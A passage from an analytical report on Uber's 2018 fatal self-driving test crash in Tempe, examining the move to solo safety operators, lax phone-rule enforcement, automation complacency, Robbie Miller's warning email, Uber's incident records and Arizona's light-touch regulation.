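Some employees raised safety concerns about the change, but Uber went ahead, according to the New York Times reporting that Morris summarised. Wakabayashi pointed out that Uber was asking more of its test drivers by sending them out alone while its cars still needed frequent help.

Barentine had to retrain the operators to work alone. He told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only the more mature software versions, partly because those needed fewer takeovers. He was worried about how many miles the operators were driving. "All my colleagues in learning development were very uneasy," he said.

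Several former operators agreed. Kelley told CityLab that the car "still wasn't ready for that second set of eyes to be removed", and an anonymous former operator from Tempe also thought the change was premature. In a later article archived by the AI Incident Database, Ian Bennett, another Pittsburgh operator, said it was easy to become complacent without a colleague. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that current and former employees also brought up the change.

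All of these people spoke publicly after Herzberg's death, when it was easy to see the change as a mistake. Uber had dismissed Kelley and the anonymous operator, and Kelley was bitter about it. The Times report is better evidence that people objected at the time. Barentine's account is too, because he described unease in the team that had to carry out the change. The only objection with a firm date is Robbie Miller's request for a second operator, which he emailed on 13 March 2018, about five months after the switch.

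Outside experts also favoured having two people in the car. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who had tested automated cars since the 1990s, told CityLab that he always had a second person with him, even though he tested only on closed tracks.

### What a second person adds

In its final report, the NTSB gave two reasons why the change had made testing riskier. Uber ATG had removed a safeguard, because a second operator could spot a hazard, act to prevent a crash and remind the driver of their duties. It had also given the remaining operator more to do, because although tagging on the tablet was easier than using a laptop, the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to do it.

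The lost safeguard had a bearing on Herzberg's death, but the extra work did not, though it may well have caused trouble on other trips. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes of the drive.

Simple arithmetic makes the lost safeguard look very valuable. Suppose an operator misses a hazard with probability 0.34, which is the share of the time that Vasquez spent looking down on her last drive while the car was moving. If a colleague misses just as many hazards, and their lapses are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is

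0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12

Two watchers would therefore miss about a third as many hazards as one. The figure of 0.34 is only a rough proxy, because a driver who looks down for two seconds can still notice a hazard that is visible for six, and a driver who is looking at the road may be thinking about something else.

Independence is the weaker assumption. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(driver misses) × P(colleague misses, given that the driver has missed)

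and the last term was probably much higher than 0.34 in an Uber test car. A colleague who is logging events spends much of the time looking at a laptop. If that colleague misses seven hazards in ten, the chance that both miss is 0.24.

The two people would also tend to lose attention at the same times. When the car does something odd, they can both start discussing it just as one of them starts typing. On a quiet road, both get bored, and each may assume the other is watching. If the colleague misses nine in ten of the hazards the driver has missed, the combined figure is 0.31, hardly better than one person alone. Even a colleague who sees a pedestrian has to warn the driver, who then has to react.

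But a companion can also make the driver miss less. Few people would watch a television show at work with a colleague sitting beside them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colleague who never looks up from the laptop still cuts the driver's chance of missing a hazard from 34% to 5%. The pair then misses 5% of hazards, less than half the 12% for two independent watchers. A chatty companion could also distract the driver, but the example shows that even if Uber was right about the co-pilot's official duties, it could have been wrong to think it could drop the role safely.

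Adam Caplinger and Flavio Beltran, operators whom Uber dismissed for taking photographs while working alone, told Wired that they would never have done it with a second person in the car. Their claim is believable, though both had an obvious interest in blaming company policy. Kelley told CityLab that a co-pilot gave the driver some stimulation on a monotonous route.

Comparing the number of near misses per mile before and after October 2017 would be a better test. Nobody has published those figures.

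### Phone violations and video checks

Uber ATG had a clear rule against phones and repeatedly reminded operators of it. Trainers covered the rule in the first week, and posters by the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait". The disciplinary policy described in the NTSB's working paper made any physical use of a phone while operating a test car a critical infraction that would result in dismissal.

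Uber ATG did not enforce its phone rule strictly. Each car had a camera facing the operator. The company told the NTSB that managers reviewed footage at random, but that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Uber ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal.

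An Uber spokeswoman told CityLab in March 2018 that the company had a zero-tolerance policy and had fired about a dozen operators for using phones. The NTSB's figure of nine may be lower because the two counts cover different periods; CityLab's has no start date.

Uber had about 400 operators across all its test cities by then, so the 18 caught breaking the rule were roughly one in 20. The true share was almost certainly higher, because managers looked mainly at footage of operators who had already been reported and were likely to miss offenders nobody had reported. If the checks caught one offender in five, for example, 90 operators had broken the rule.

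The figure also can't show whether phone use increased once operators worked alone. The NTSB gives only a total for April to February, which includes about six months of mostly two-person crews and four or five of mostly solo driving.

Uber ATG relied on operators to report themselves and each other. This became harder after the change to one operator, because the colleague in the next seat had been the person most likely to see a driver pick up a phone. In early 2018 Beltran, who had designed the "It can wait" poster, photographed a plane's contrail, and Uber found out only because an operator in a passing test car looked across and saw him.

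Caplinger's case also shows the limits of self-reporting. On his first day alone in a car in Pittsburgh, he photographed something at a red light and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of him still typing after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he told Wired. The managers fired him to set an example, and his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to report themselves.

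Supervisors didn't check more often because they were busy and the mileage was growing fast. One also told Wired that they didn't want operators to think the company was spying on them. Barentine recalled that regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to drop off in Tempe.

Regular checks would not have taken long. Watching five minutes of video a week for each of Tempe's 254 operators would have taken 21 hours a week, or about 80 minutes for each of the 16 supervisors. Supervisors could have seen whether operators were using their phones and whether they were keeping their hands over the steering wheel, as the rules required. The NTSB also thought supervisors could have used the footage for coaching, since even well-meaning operators find it hard to stay attentive.

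### Vasquez's record and her last drive

Nothing in Vasquez's file would have worried a supervisor. Uber ATG had never disciplined her, and no colleague had reported her. In the ten years before the crash she had four traffic violations and no reportable crashes. Two of the violations, both for speeding, fell within three years of her hiring in June 2017, and Uber ATG's hiring rules allowed three minor ones. Barentine recalled that she took the training very seriously. She received a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

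The bonus rewarded professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether someone watches the road when alone in the car at 10 p.m. Uber ATG could have learned that only from the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and her supervisor did not report watching any. Her clean record is therefore very weak evidence of how she behaved when alone.

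Weekly checks might have caught the operator watching her phone. She worked alone for about 20 weeks. If she watched her phone on one shift in ten, and a five-minute sample from such a shift was enough to reveal it, 20 random samples, one a week, would have had nearly a 90% chance of including at least one of those shifts. If she first did it on the night of the crash, reviewing earlier footage could not have helped, though knowing that someone might be watching could have deterred her. Nobody has published an analysis of her earlier drives.

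The inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez's last drive. About 15 minutes before setting off, while the car was still in the garage, she took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. The car then spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down towards the console for 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes.

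Her longest continuous look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

The NTSB's analysis found that the operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, or about eight times a minute. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about 200 feet, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Tempe police counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, a similar rate of about nine a minute, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

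What she was looking at is still in dispute. Her video-service account streamed a television show from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She told investigators that this phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued that the phone she kept glancing at was not the one playing the show. The answer might matter a great deal to the criminal charge against her, but it matters less to a study of Uber's supervision, because the camera recorded her looking away from the road for a third of the drive.

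### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has come to expect it to work. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency, and found that Uber ATG had not adequately recognised the risk or developed effective ways to control it.

Research on complacency is older than self-driving cars. The NTSB cites studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, as well as its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. People are less prone to complacency when the task is simple, but they are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails.

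Google saw the problem of inattention in its own cars in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road and be ready to take over. Wired reports that they instead typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept at highway speed, and that Google ended the experiment within weeks.

The NTSB had also warned about inattentive drivers before the Tempe crash. In 2017, after investigating a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a driver had relied too heavily on a partly automated car, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stopped paying attention and to alert them. The recommendation went to carmakers selling such cars, not to companies testing prototypes, but it was available to anyone planning to leave one person in charge of an automated car.

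Former Uber operators described the same effect. One Pittsburgh operator told Wired that staying focused had been easier in the "wild bronco" days, when the cars went wrong often and dramatically. Bennett said it was hard to remain fully vigilant "when nothing crazy happens with the car for months". Kelley told CityLab that his attention faded some hours into a night shift. But Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, so long shifts don't explain this crash.

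In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to the term "automation complacency", which he calls a concept from folk psychology that "places the fault in the human's head". He thinks that Vasquez's 72 routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the NTSB was wrong to name her as the probable cause after recognising this. His criticism has some force, because "complacency" sounds like a character flaw, and an engineer who knows that people can't do a task well shouldn't build a safety system that depends on their doing it.

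Green's account doesn't fit all of the evidence, though. A loss of vigilance suggests attention that drifts over time, but Vasquez had set up her phone before leaving the garage, and the show began streaming at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. If she was watching it, she had decided to do so before the car began driving itself that evening. Complacency could still explain why this seemed safe to her after months of uneventful drives, but most operators presumably didn't make the same choice.

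The two former operators who spoke to CityLab blamed Uber for a job that wore down their attention, but they also thought that Vasquez bore much of the responsibility. "Her one job was to be there to monitor," said the anonymous one, whom Uber had dismissed for using a phone at the wheel. Both can be true, because Uber could expect some of its several hundred operators to stop watching, even though it couldn't know which ones, and each operator was still responsible for doing the job.

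### Complacency in a car that failed often

Complacency seems an odd explanation for why Vasquez trusted the car enough to look away for 26 seconds, because complacency grows as failures become rarer, and Uber's cars failed far more often than its competitors' did. She had driven the Tempe loop 73 times under automated control, or about 818 miles. At one intervention every 13 miles, she would have taken over about 63 times on that route alone. (Wired includes the two laps on the night of the crash in the 73, and excluding them would lower the estimate by one or two.)

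Part of the answer is that attention is better measured in time than in miles. On her last drive, Vasquez returned to the same section of Mill Avenue after about 23.5 minutes, averaging nearly 30 mph. Judging by the NTSB's figures for her driving hours, her laps over her whole time at Uber averaged about 35 minutes, or a little under 20 mph. Those speeds give the following waits between interventions.

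| Miles per intervention | Interventions in 818 miles | Average time between them at 20 to 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 818 | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 3 | 273 | 6 to 9 minutes |
| 13 | 63 | 26 to 39 minutes |

At Uber's target of 13 miles between takeovers, an operator would go about half an hour without having to touch the wheel, which is long enough to watch an episode of a television show.

The anonymous operator from Tempe, who had worked on the same loop, told CityLab that "an hour or two hours" could pass without a takeover. If interventions came at random every 13 miles on average, between a tenth and a fifth of the gaps between them would last more than an hour. With an average of three miles, fewer than one in 700 would. His account therefore fits the 13-mile figure much better than the range of one to three miles in Miller's email. Miller may have counted more kinds of takeover, or the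 loop may have been easier than Uber's other routes, since the fleet had practised on it about 50,000 times.

If Miller's figure did apply to the loop, Vasquez would have had to take over every few minutes, so it would be hard to say that the car's reliability had made her complacent. On the night of the crash, however, the tablet recorded only one disengagement in 39 minutes, a routine one.

The kind of failure probably mattered as well as the number. In March 2017 about one takeover in 245 was critical. Vasquez had 152 hours of automated driving on all routes, or about 3,000 to 4,600 miles at 20 to 30 mph. At one intervention per 13 miles, she would have had roughly 230 to 350 interventions. If the 2017 share still held, about one of those was critical. If the fleet was still averaging 196 miles between critical interventions, she would have had about 15 to 23 of them, or one every seven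 to ten hours. Critical interventions at the higher rate should have kept her more alert than at the lower one, but even then most evenings would have included several hours without one.

Unnecessary braking may even have made operators trust the cars more. The former operators told CityLab that the cars were often too sensitive to obstructions, including some that didn't exist. "Sometimes the car would brake because of steam coming up from a pothole," said the one from Tempe. An operator who sees a car brake for steam learns that its software is unreliable, but may also conclude that it will certainly brake for a person. Describing the temptation to look away, the same man said that "if anything happens, the car is going to react."

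It also helps if an operator can tell where failures are likely. Gerdes recalled an early form of adaptive cruise control that could detect only moving objects, so drivers knew to watch for stopped traffic. Uber's cars had known trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles, according to Wakabayashi, and an operator could see those coming. An open stretch of Mill Avenue at night gave no such cue. Vasquez's lawyers wrote that she had never encountered a jaywalker in her 73 laps. She and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing, but that may have been on other routes. If her lawyers are right, she had learned nothing from her 63 or so interventions on the loop about how the car would respond to someone crossing the road in front of it.

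## Robbie Miller's email of 13 March 2018

On Tuesday 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller emailed Uber ATG's leaders asking them to put a second person back in every car, five months after the division began sending operators out alone. The 890-word email also criticised much of how the company tested its cars. It is the most detailed warning journalists have found that reached the head of the division before Herzberg died the following Sunday.

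### Miller and the people he wrote to

Miller worked on Google's self-driving cars until 2016, then left for Otto, the truck start-up that Uber bought later that year. He became an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, according to an Ars Technica article that the blogger Borepatch (2018) quotes in *Why Uber's self-driving car killed that woman*.

Miller sent the email to Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber ATG, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. Amir Efrati of The Information obtained the email and published it in December 2018, nine months after the crash. Gizmodo reported that Efrati had corroborated its claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees.

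Miller left Uber for another job three days after sending the email. A departing manager can be blunt without risking his career, but he also has less reason to double-check a complaint. A sceptic might also suspect a grudge, because Miller had worked for Anthony Levandowski at both Google and Otto, and Uber had fired Levandowski in 2017. By the time the email became public, Miller was working for Levandowski again at a new truck start-up, according to MyJoyOnline.

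These reasons for caution apply more to Miller's later statements about Uber than to the email itself. He wrote the email privately, before anyone had died, so hindsight can't have shaped it.

Miller was also writing about a programme he didn't run. He told the executives that the truck project had relatively good safety procedures but that those for the cars were extremely inadequate, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The two projects overlapped, though. Uber ATG did its highway testing in Volvo XC90s, the same model as the car that hit Herzberg, with software set up to drive like a truck, according to the NTSB's report on the car's automation. Miller could therefore probably observe much of the car programme.

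### What he claimed

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said the usual causes were poor behaviour by the operator and the self-driving technology. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) quoted only the words about operators, which makes the email look more like a complaint about them than it was.

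Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". According to The Verge, he also reported near misses as often as every 100 miles and one takeover every one to three miles.

Miller thought Uber ATG was too lenient with its operators. He wrote that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal and that several drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained". Dismissal was more common for phone use, on which Uber had an unusually strict rule. The company had dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught using phones.

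SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) also reports Miller as saying that operators often did not pay attention. If he did write that, it would be the closest he came to predicting what happened in Vasquez's car. But the article doesn't quote him on this, and other reports of the email don't mention it, so it is probably a loose paraphrase of "poor behavior".

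### Three incidents

In November 2017, a test car did something dangerous and nearly caused a crash. The driver told his or her superiors, who ignored the report. A few days later Miller noticed it and urged the team to investigate, and the team ignored him too. When he pressed several of the people responsible, they told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time". Two weeks passed before anyone qualified to analyse the car's logs looked at them. (Packt has Miller preparing the report himself, but the Ars Technica article that Borepatch quotes is clear that the driver raised the problem first.)

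The people who brushed Miller off may have been telling the truth. The fleet was driving about 84,000 miles a week in late 2017, so one near miss every 100 miles would mean 840 a week, more than a small team could study carefully. But that is a reason to run fewer cars, since near misses are among the most useful results of a test programme. At Miller's rates there were 150 near misses for every collision, so a team that kept up with them would have had many chances to find a dangerous fault before it caused any damage.

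Delay was risky because the cars shared their software. On the night of the crash, all of Uber ATG's 2017 Volvos ran the same system. If the software caused the November incident, every car running that version had the same fault. The fleet drove roughly 168,000 miles in the two weeks before someone checked.

In another incident, a car left the road and drove along a sidewalk for several metres. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) places it in Pittsburgh. The headline also dates it to the days before Herzberg's death, but that may be the date of the email, since Gizmodo describes the accidents in the email as coming from the previous months. Miller wrote that Uber had "essentially ignored" the incident until he spoke up, and that he wouldn't have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks over the same behaviour.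 He had left Google two years earlier, so his comment about Waymo was an informed guess.

MyJoyOnline describes a near-collision in which a vehicle in the next lane had to swerve to miss the Uber car. None of the reports dates the near-collision, so it could be the November incident. It is the most worrying of the incidents because another driver prevented the crash, and it seems that neither the software nor the operator had acted in time. Unlike a count of takeovers, it is direct evidence that operators sometimes failed to take over.

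Smart Cities Dive lists "a collision" among the events that Uber was slow to investigate. The Verge's report, which it cites, has a "near collision", so Smart Cities Dive may have left out "near" by mistake.

### What he asked for

Miller's requests, as Packt, MyJoyOnline and Smart Cities Dive report them, were to:

- put two people in every car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the software and log its mistakes;
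- cut the fleet by as much as 85%;
- let everyone on the project, from developers to operators, ground the fleet if they saw a safety problem;
- stop testing after every accident and review every incident immediately, even minor ones;
- give more staff access to the database of incident reports;
- train the operators better.

*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) also quotes Miller's broader request that the unit work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety".

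Cutting the fleet was his most drastic proposal, and several of the others depended on it. Because cars were damaged nearly every other day, a rule to stop after every accident would have kept them parked for much of the month. If the fleet had driven 85% fewer miles at the same accident rate, it would have had about two accidents a month, and a pause after each would have been practical. A smaller fleet would also have made two-person crews easy to staff, because running 15% of the cars with twice as many people in each takes only 30% of the operator hours.

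Miller suspected that cutting the fleet's mileage by 85% would not have slowed development, because the cars were already collecting "more than enough data". Weekly mileage had roughly quadrupled since March 2017, and the cut would have reduced it from 84,000 miles to about 12,600. At one takeover every one to three miles, engineers would still have had 4,200 to 12,600 takeovers to study each week, surely more than they could examine closely.

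A smaller fleet finds rare faults more slowly. A fault that occurs once in 500,000 miles would appear about every six weeks at 84,000 miles a week, and about every 40 weeks at 12,600. That delay would be a serious objection to cutting the fleet if the software had only rare faults left, but Uber ATG's drivers still had to intervene every few miles, so its engineers had plenty of common faults to fix first.

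Miller's figure of 85% was a guess, which he introduced with "I suspect". But halving the fleet would also have helped, and it would have freed just enough operators to restore two-person crews without hiring anyone.

### How Uber responded

The executives reportedly did not reply to Miller, but his superior told him that the team would review the issue. Uber told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that a manager had answered the email, had said the company would look into Miller's claims, and had a plan to review them. The two accounts are consistent if the manager was Miller's superior. Neither describes any change to the tests before 18 March.

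After the crash, Uber included Miller's concerns in its internal safety review. When his email became public, the company sent several news outlets the same statement, saying that its staff were concentrating on a safe return to road tests. Uber promised safety improvements before any such return, but did not confirm or dispute any of Miller's figures.

Meyhofer may have received two warnings that week. A Business Insider investigation, published before Efrati's, describes an email that a lead safety driver sent Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. It listed many grievances about how Uber ATG ran the operator programme. Drivers complained that they worked long hours and didn't know what they should be testing. They felt that they were driving in circles and that their feedback changed nothing. Their main complaint was the switch from two operators to one.

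These were probably two different emails, although they overlap on that last point and Business Insider's sources may have been describing Miller's inaccurately. Miller was a manager in the truck programme, and his email, as journalists quote it, is about accidents rather than working conditions. If there were two emails, two people in different jobs asked the head of the division for the same change within a few days.

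Several people told Business Insider that Meyhofer had been getting frustrated with people he saw as naysayers. According to the article, he had no chance to act on the safety driver's email before the crash.

### Checking the February figures

If Uber damaged a car every other day in February, it had 14 collisions that month. At one collision every 15,000 miles, the fleet would have driven about 210,000 miles.

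Uber's published mileage was somewhat higher. According to The Verge, the fleet drove its second million miles in 100 days. That is 10,000 miles a day, or 280,000 in a 28-day month. The figure of 84,000 miles a week comes to 336,000 over the same period. The table shows Miller's rates applied to each total.

| Basis for the mileage | Miles in February 2018 | Collisions at one per 15,000 miles | Near misses at one per 100 miles |
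|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's two accident figures | 210,000 | 14 | 2,100 |
| A million miles in 100 days | 280,000 | 19 | 2,800 |
| 84,000 miles a week | 336,000 | 22 | 3,360 |

The gap does not seriously weaken Miller's account. Some collisions may have left no damage, or two cars may have come back damaged on the same day. The cars may also have driven less in February than in late 2017. The mileage may include trucks, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* suggests, in which case the cars drove a little less than the total. Miller was also writing an email, and "nearly every other day" is obviously a round figure.

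Miller's accident figures are consistent with each other and roughly consistent with what Uber said in public. But the agreement between his own figures is limited evidence that they are right, because he may have calculated one from the other. If he divided a month's mileage by the number of damaged cars, the two figures would agree even if the count of damaged cars was wrong.

Miller's near-miss figure, "as frequently as every 100 miles" in The Verge's wording, is harder to accept at face value. In March 2017 the cars averaged 196 miles between critical interventions. If his near misses were the same kind of event, such events had become about twice as frequent over a year of development. More likely, he counted milder events as well, or 100 miles was the worst figure rather than the average. The Verge's wording allows for either explanation.

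### The 37 incidents in Uber's records

After Herzberg's death, Uber ATG gave the NTSB its records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode. They happened at its five test locations between September 2016 and March 2018.

In 33 of the 37 crashes, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two others, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car. The test car hit something in only two crashes. In one it hit a bent bollard sticking out of a bicycle lane into its path, and in the other the operator hit a parked car while swerving away from an oncoming vehicle.

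Uber's records don't seem to match Miller's description of the programme. Uber's cars reached two million automated miles in December 2017, so at 10,000 to 12,000 miles a day they would have reached about three million by the time of the crash. That works out to about one recorded incident every 81,000 miles, and one every 1.5 million miles in which the test car hit something. At Miller's rate of one collision every 15,000 miles, the cars would have had about 200 collisions over that distance.

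Miller's figure covers only February, so it is fairer to compare it with that month's incidents than to apply it to a year and a half. The fleet drove about a tenth of its three million miles that month. If the 37 incidents were spread evenly over the mileage, about four happened in February, while Miller's figure implies 14 damaged cars. Unless February was an exceptionally bad month, about ten of those cases are missing from the records that Uber gave the NTSB.

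#### Manual driving

Uber's list covers only cars that were driving themselves. Operators also drove by hand, for instance to map new routes, and a manager worried about accidents would have had no reason to leave out those that happened during manual driving. Miller's wording supports this explanation, since he blamed operators as well as technology, and "infractions for poor driving" sounds like a reference to human driving.

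Manual driving would have to account for a lot of damage, though. Uber's manual mileage isn't public, but suppose, for illustration, that the cars drove a quarter as far manually as they did automatically, or about 75,000 miles in February. Ten damaged cars would then mean one every 7,500 miles. At that rate, a motorist who drove 12,000 miles a year would damage the car about three times every two years. That would be a very poor record for a professional driver, unless most of the damage was trivial.

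#### Minor damage

Much of the damage may have been trivial. Someone looking at cars in a garage would count a scraped wheel or a cracked mirror as damage, but a company might never record it as a "crash". Still, Uber's threshold for recording incidents can't have been very high, because the list includes an incident involving a bollard and two cases of vandalism. If the company recorded a pedestrian damaging a parked test car, it should also have recorded a test car scraping a wall, though it is unclear whether it did so consistently.

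Some damage may have happened away from public roads. Employees told Business Insider that Uber's track testing was disorganised, with each team testing in its own way and nobody overseeing the whole. If a car was damaged by hitting a barrier on a test track, the collision might not appear in Uber's records.

#### Who hit whom

Miller blamed most accidents on Uber's operators and technology, while according to Uber's records, other drivers ran into its cars in nearly nine out of ten crashes. Both accounts could be true of some crashes, because a car that brakes for no good reason is likely to be hit from behind. Former operators recalled cars braking for steam. The NTSB's summary of the records gives the number of rear-end crashes but not what the test cars did just before them.

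This doesn't explain the phrase "hitting things", however, because a car that another driver hits from behind has not hit anything. Either Miller used the phrase loosely for any contact, or nearly all the collisions he had in mind were outside the scope of Uber's list.

#### Missing records

Uber's list might also be incomplete, because the company supplied it and the NTSB's reports don't describe any independent check. Miller complained that managers ignored incident reports and that too few people could see the database. But there is no evidence that the company withheld crashes from investigators, and the difference in scope could explain the gap.

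Even a complete list of crashes would have left out the worst incidents in Miller's email. Neither the car on the sidewalk nor the one that another driver swerved to avoid fits any of the categories that make up the 37 crashes. Someone who looked only at crashes in automated mode would have concluded that other people kept bumping into Uber's cars and that the cars were fairly harmless.

Uber's repair log for February 2018 would easily settle the dispute if it recorded what each car hit and whether the car was driving itself, but nobody has published it. Without it, the most plausible reading is that Miller's count was roughly right for damage of all kinds, and that only a small part of the damage happened while the software was driving. He is unlikely to have invented the problem, since 20 employees backed up his claims, but they could agree that accidents were common without knowing whether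 there were four or 14 in a given month.

### The email as a warning

According to Corbett's headline, a former manager said the accident could have been prevented. Miller sent his email before the accident, so he can't have said this there, and Corbett quotes no later comment from him. In the passages journalists have quoted, Miller doesn't predict that a car will kill somebody.

Miller identified several weaknesses that mattered in Tempe. He thought Uber ATG had too few people in each car with only one, did not manage its operators properly, and had more cars on the road than it could safely supervise. Five days later, the operator in Tempe was alone in her car, with nobody checking on her, and spent a third of the drive looking down.

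The details of Miller's email match the crash less closely. Miller complained about operators who broke the rules repeatedly and kept their jobs, but Uber had never disciplined Vasquez, so firing every repeat offender would not have removed her. Better vetting probably wouldn't have either, since she met Uber's hiring rules and had impressed her trainer. His accident figures are even less relevant to the crash. A car scraping a bollard is a sign that something is wrong with the car or its driver, but it reveals very little about what the software will do when a woman walks a bicycle across a dark road.

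The quoted passages also contain nothing about phones, pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, or emergency braking. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) discusses the email alongside reports that Uber had limited its software's braking and disabled Volvo's own pedestrian-detecting brakes. Those decisions were important in the crash, but they became known through other sources. An executive who read the email carefully would have learned that the programme was badly run, but not how the fatal crash would happen.

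That may not matter much, because Miller's remedies didn't depend on predicting the accident. A second person in the car could have caught many kinds of failure, including an operator's inattention. If Uber had cut its mileage by 85%, the chance of a fatal crash in any given week would have fallen by about 85%, whatever the cause, provided the remaining miles were no more dangerous than before.

The five days between Miller's email and Herzberg's death were long enough for Uber to stop testing. It halted its road tests everywhere the day after she died, so it could have done the same on 14 March. Bringing back two-person crews would have taken little longer, since the Tempe centre probably had enough people on each shift for most of its cars, and it could have kept any cars it couldn't staff off the road.

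Five days was not long enough to investigate everything in the email, retrain the operators or change the culture of a division with more than 1,000 employees. The executives had only three full working days before the weekend, and companies do not normally ground a whole fleet immediately because of a complaint from a departing manager in another programme. A warning that came just before a disaster is also easy to overrate. A large test programme probably produces many angry emails, and Efrati would have had much less reason to publish this one if nobody had died. Business Insider's story about the safety driver suggests that such complaints were not rare at Uber ATG.

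The best reply to this defence is that Miller's main claim was easy to check. An executive who doubted that a car came back damaged nearly every other day could have asked for February's repair records and had an answer the same day. If Miller was right, Uber would have lost little by pausing. The fleet would have driven perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 fewer miles between the email and the crash, and he thought the company didn't need most of those miles. At the rates he gave, driving them would have led to three or four more collisions and 500 to 600 near misses.

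Uber ATG had taken two weeks to get a qualified person to look at the logs of a single near-collision, so it was unlikely to finish a review of the whole programme in the five days between Miller's email and Herzberg's death. But Miller had already raised that near-collision with several of the people responsible for the tests at least three months before Herzberg died.

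## What Arizona and the public could see

Miller's email became public only nine months after Herzberg's death, so nobody outside Uber could have acted on it before the crash. Other signs of trouble had been in the news for a year or more when it happened. Arizona also had the power to stop the tests, and its governor used it to suspend them eight days after she died.

### Red lights in San Francisco

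In December 2016, people saw Uber's self-driving cars run red lights in San Francisco. Uber first blamed one of its human drivers, but in February 2017 it emerged that the self-driving system had been at fault, as Morris recounted after the Tempe crash.

Even if the software was to blame, the person at the wheel had failed to stop the car, probably with a second employee in the passenger seat. In the Tempe crash, too, the software did something dangerous and the operator didn't correct it. The red-light incidents were a precursor only in that broad sense, because a fault in handling traffic signals has little to do with recognising a woman pushing a bicycle.

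The episode also gave outsiders reason to doubt Uber's accounts of incidents. Uber had the cars' data and was better placed than anyone to find out what had happened, yet its wrong explanation stood for about two months. That may have been an honest mistake, but by February 2017 any official who followed the news knew that Uber's accounts could be wrong, and a state that left Uber to supervise itself was relying on them.

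California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company lacked a testing permit. Morris instead credits San Francisco's regulators with quickly stopping the tests after the red-light incident. That incident may have made the department less patient, but the department didn't have to prove that the cars were dangerous. Uber then moved them to Arizona.

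### March 2017

In March 2017 a collision in Tempe left one of Uber's self-driving cars on its side. Tempe police found that Uber was not at fault.

The crash was dramatic, but outsiders could learn little about the software from it. If the car was driving itself, the collision should be among the 37 in Uber's records, presumably as one of the eight sideswipes. A finding on fault doesn't establish whether a more cautiously driven car, or a more alert operator, could have avoided the other vehicle. Without knowing that, there is no good reason to call the crash a precursor of Herzberg's death.

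Recode published leaked figures the same month, a year before the crash, so Arizona officials could have read that operators were taking over about once every 0.8 miles. Morris wrote that the state took no action despite these warnings, and that in the week after Herzberg died, its officials repeated that they had no plans to change their hands-off approach.

The facts most relevant to her death were harder to find. The New York Times reported the switch to one operator only after the crash, although anyone in Tempe could have noticed it by looking into the cars. Uber had not published its phone violations, its list of crashes or the limits on its software's braking. Since September 2017, federal guidance had encouraged companies to publish a report on their approach to safety, but Uber ATG did not publish one until November 2018, according to the NTSB.

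A well-informed official in early 2018 would therefore have known that Uber's software was immature and that the company's explanations were sometimes wrong. The official probably would not have known that operators were working alone with hardly any checks, though Arizona was free to ask.

### Arizona's two orders

Governor Ducey's first executive order on self-driving cars took effect on 25 August 2015. It allowed companies to test and operate them on public roads with or without anyone inside. Its only requirement for operating the cars was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should direct the car's movement if necessary. The order didn't require the state's transport department to collect applications, so Uber never filed one. Uber had no duty to report interventions to the state.

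Ducey signed a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It imposed new conditions on companies testing cars with nobody inside. They had to give the transport department a written statement that their cars:

- met federal vehicle safety standards or had an exemption;
- could reach a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, if the automated system failed;
- met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

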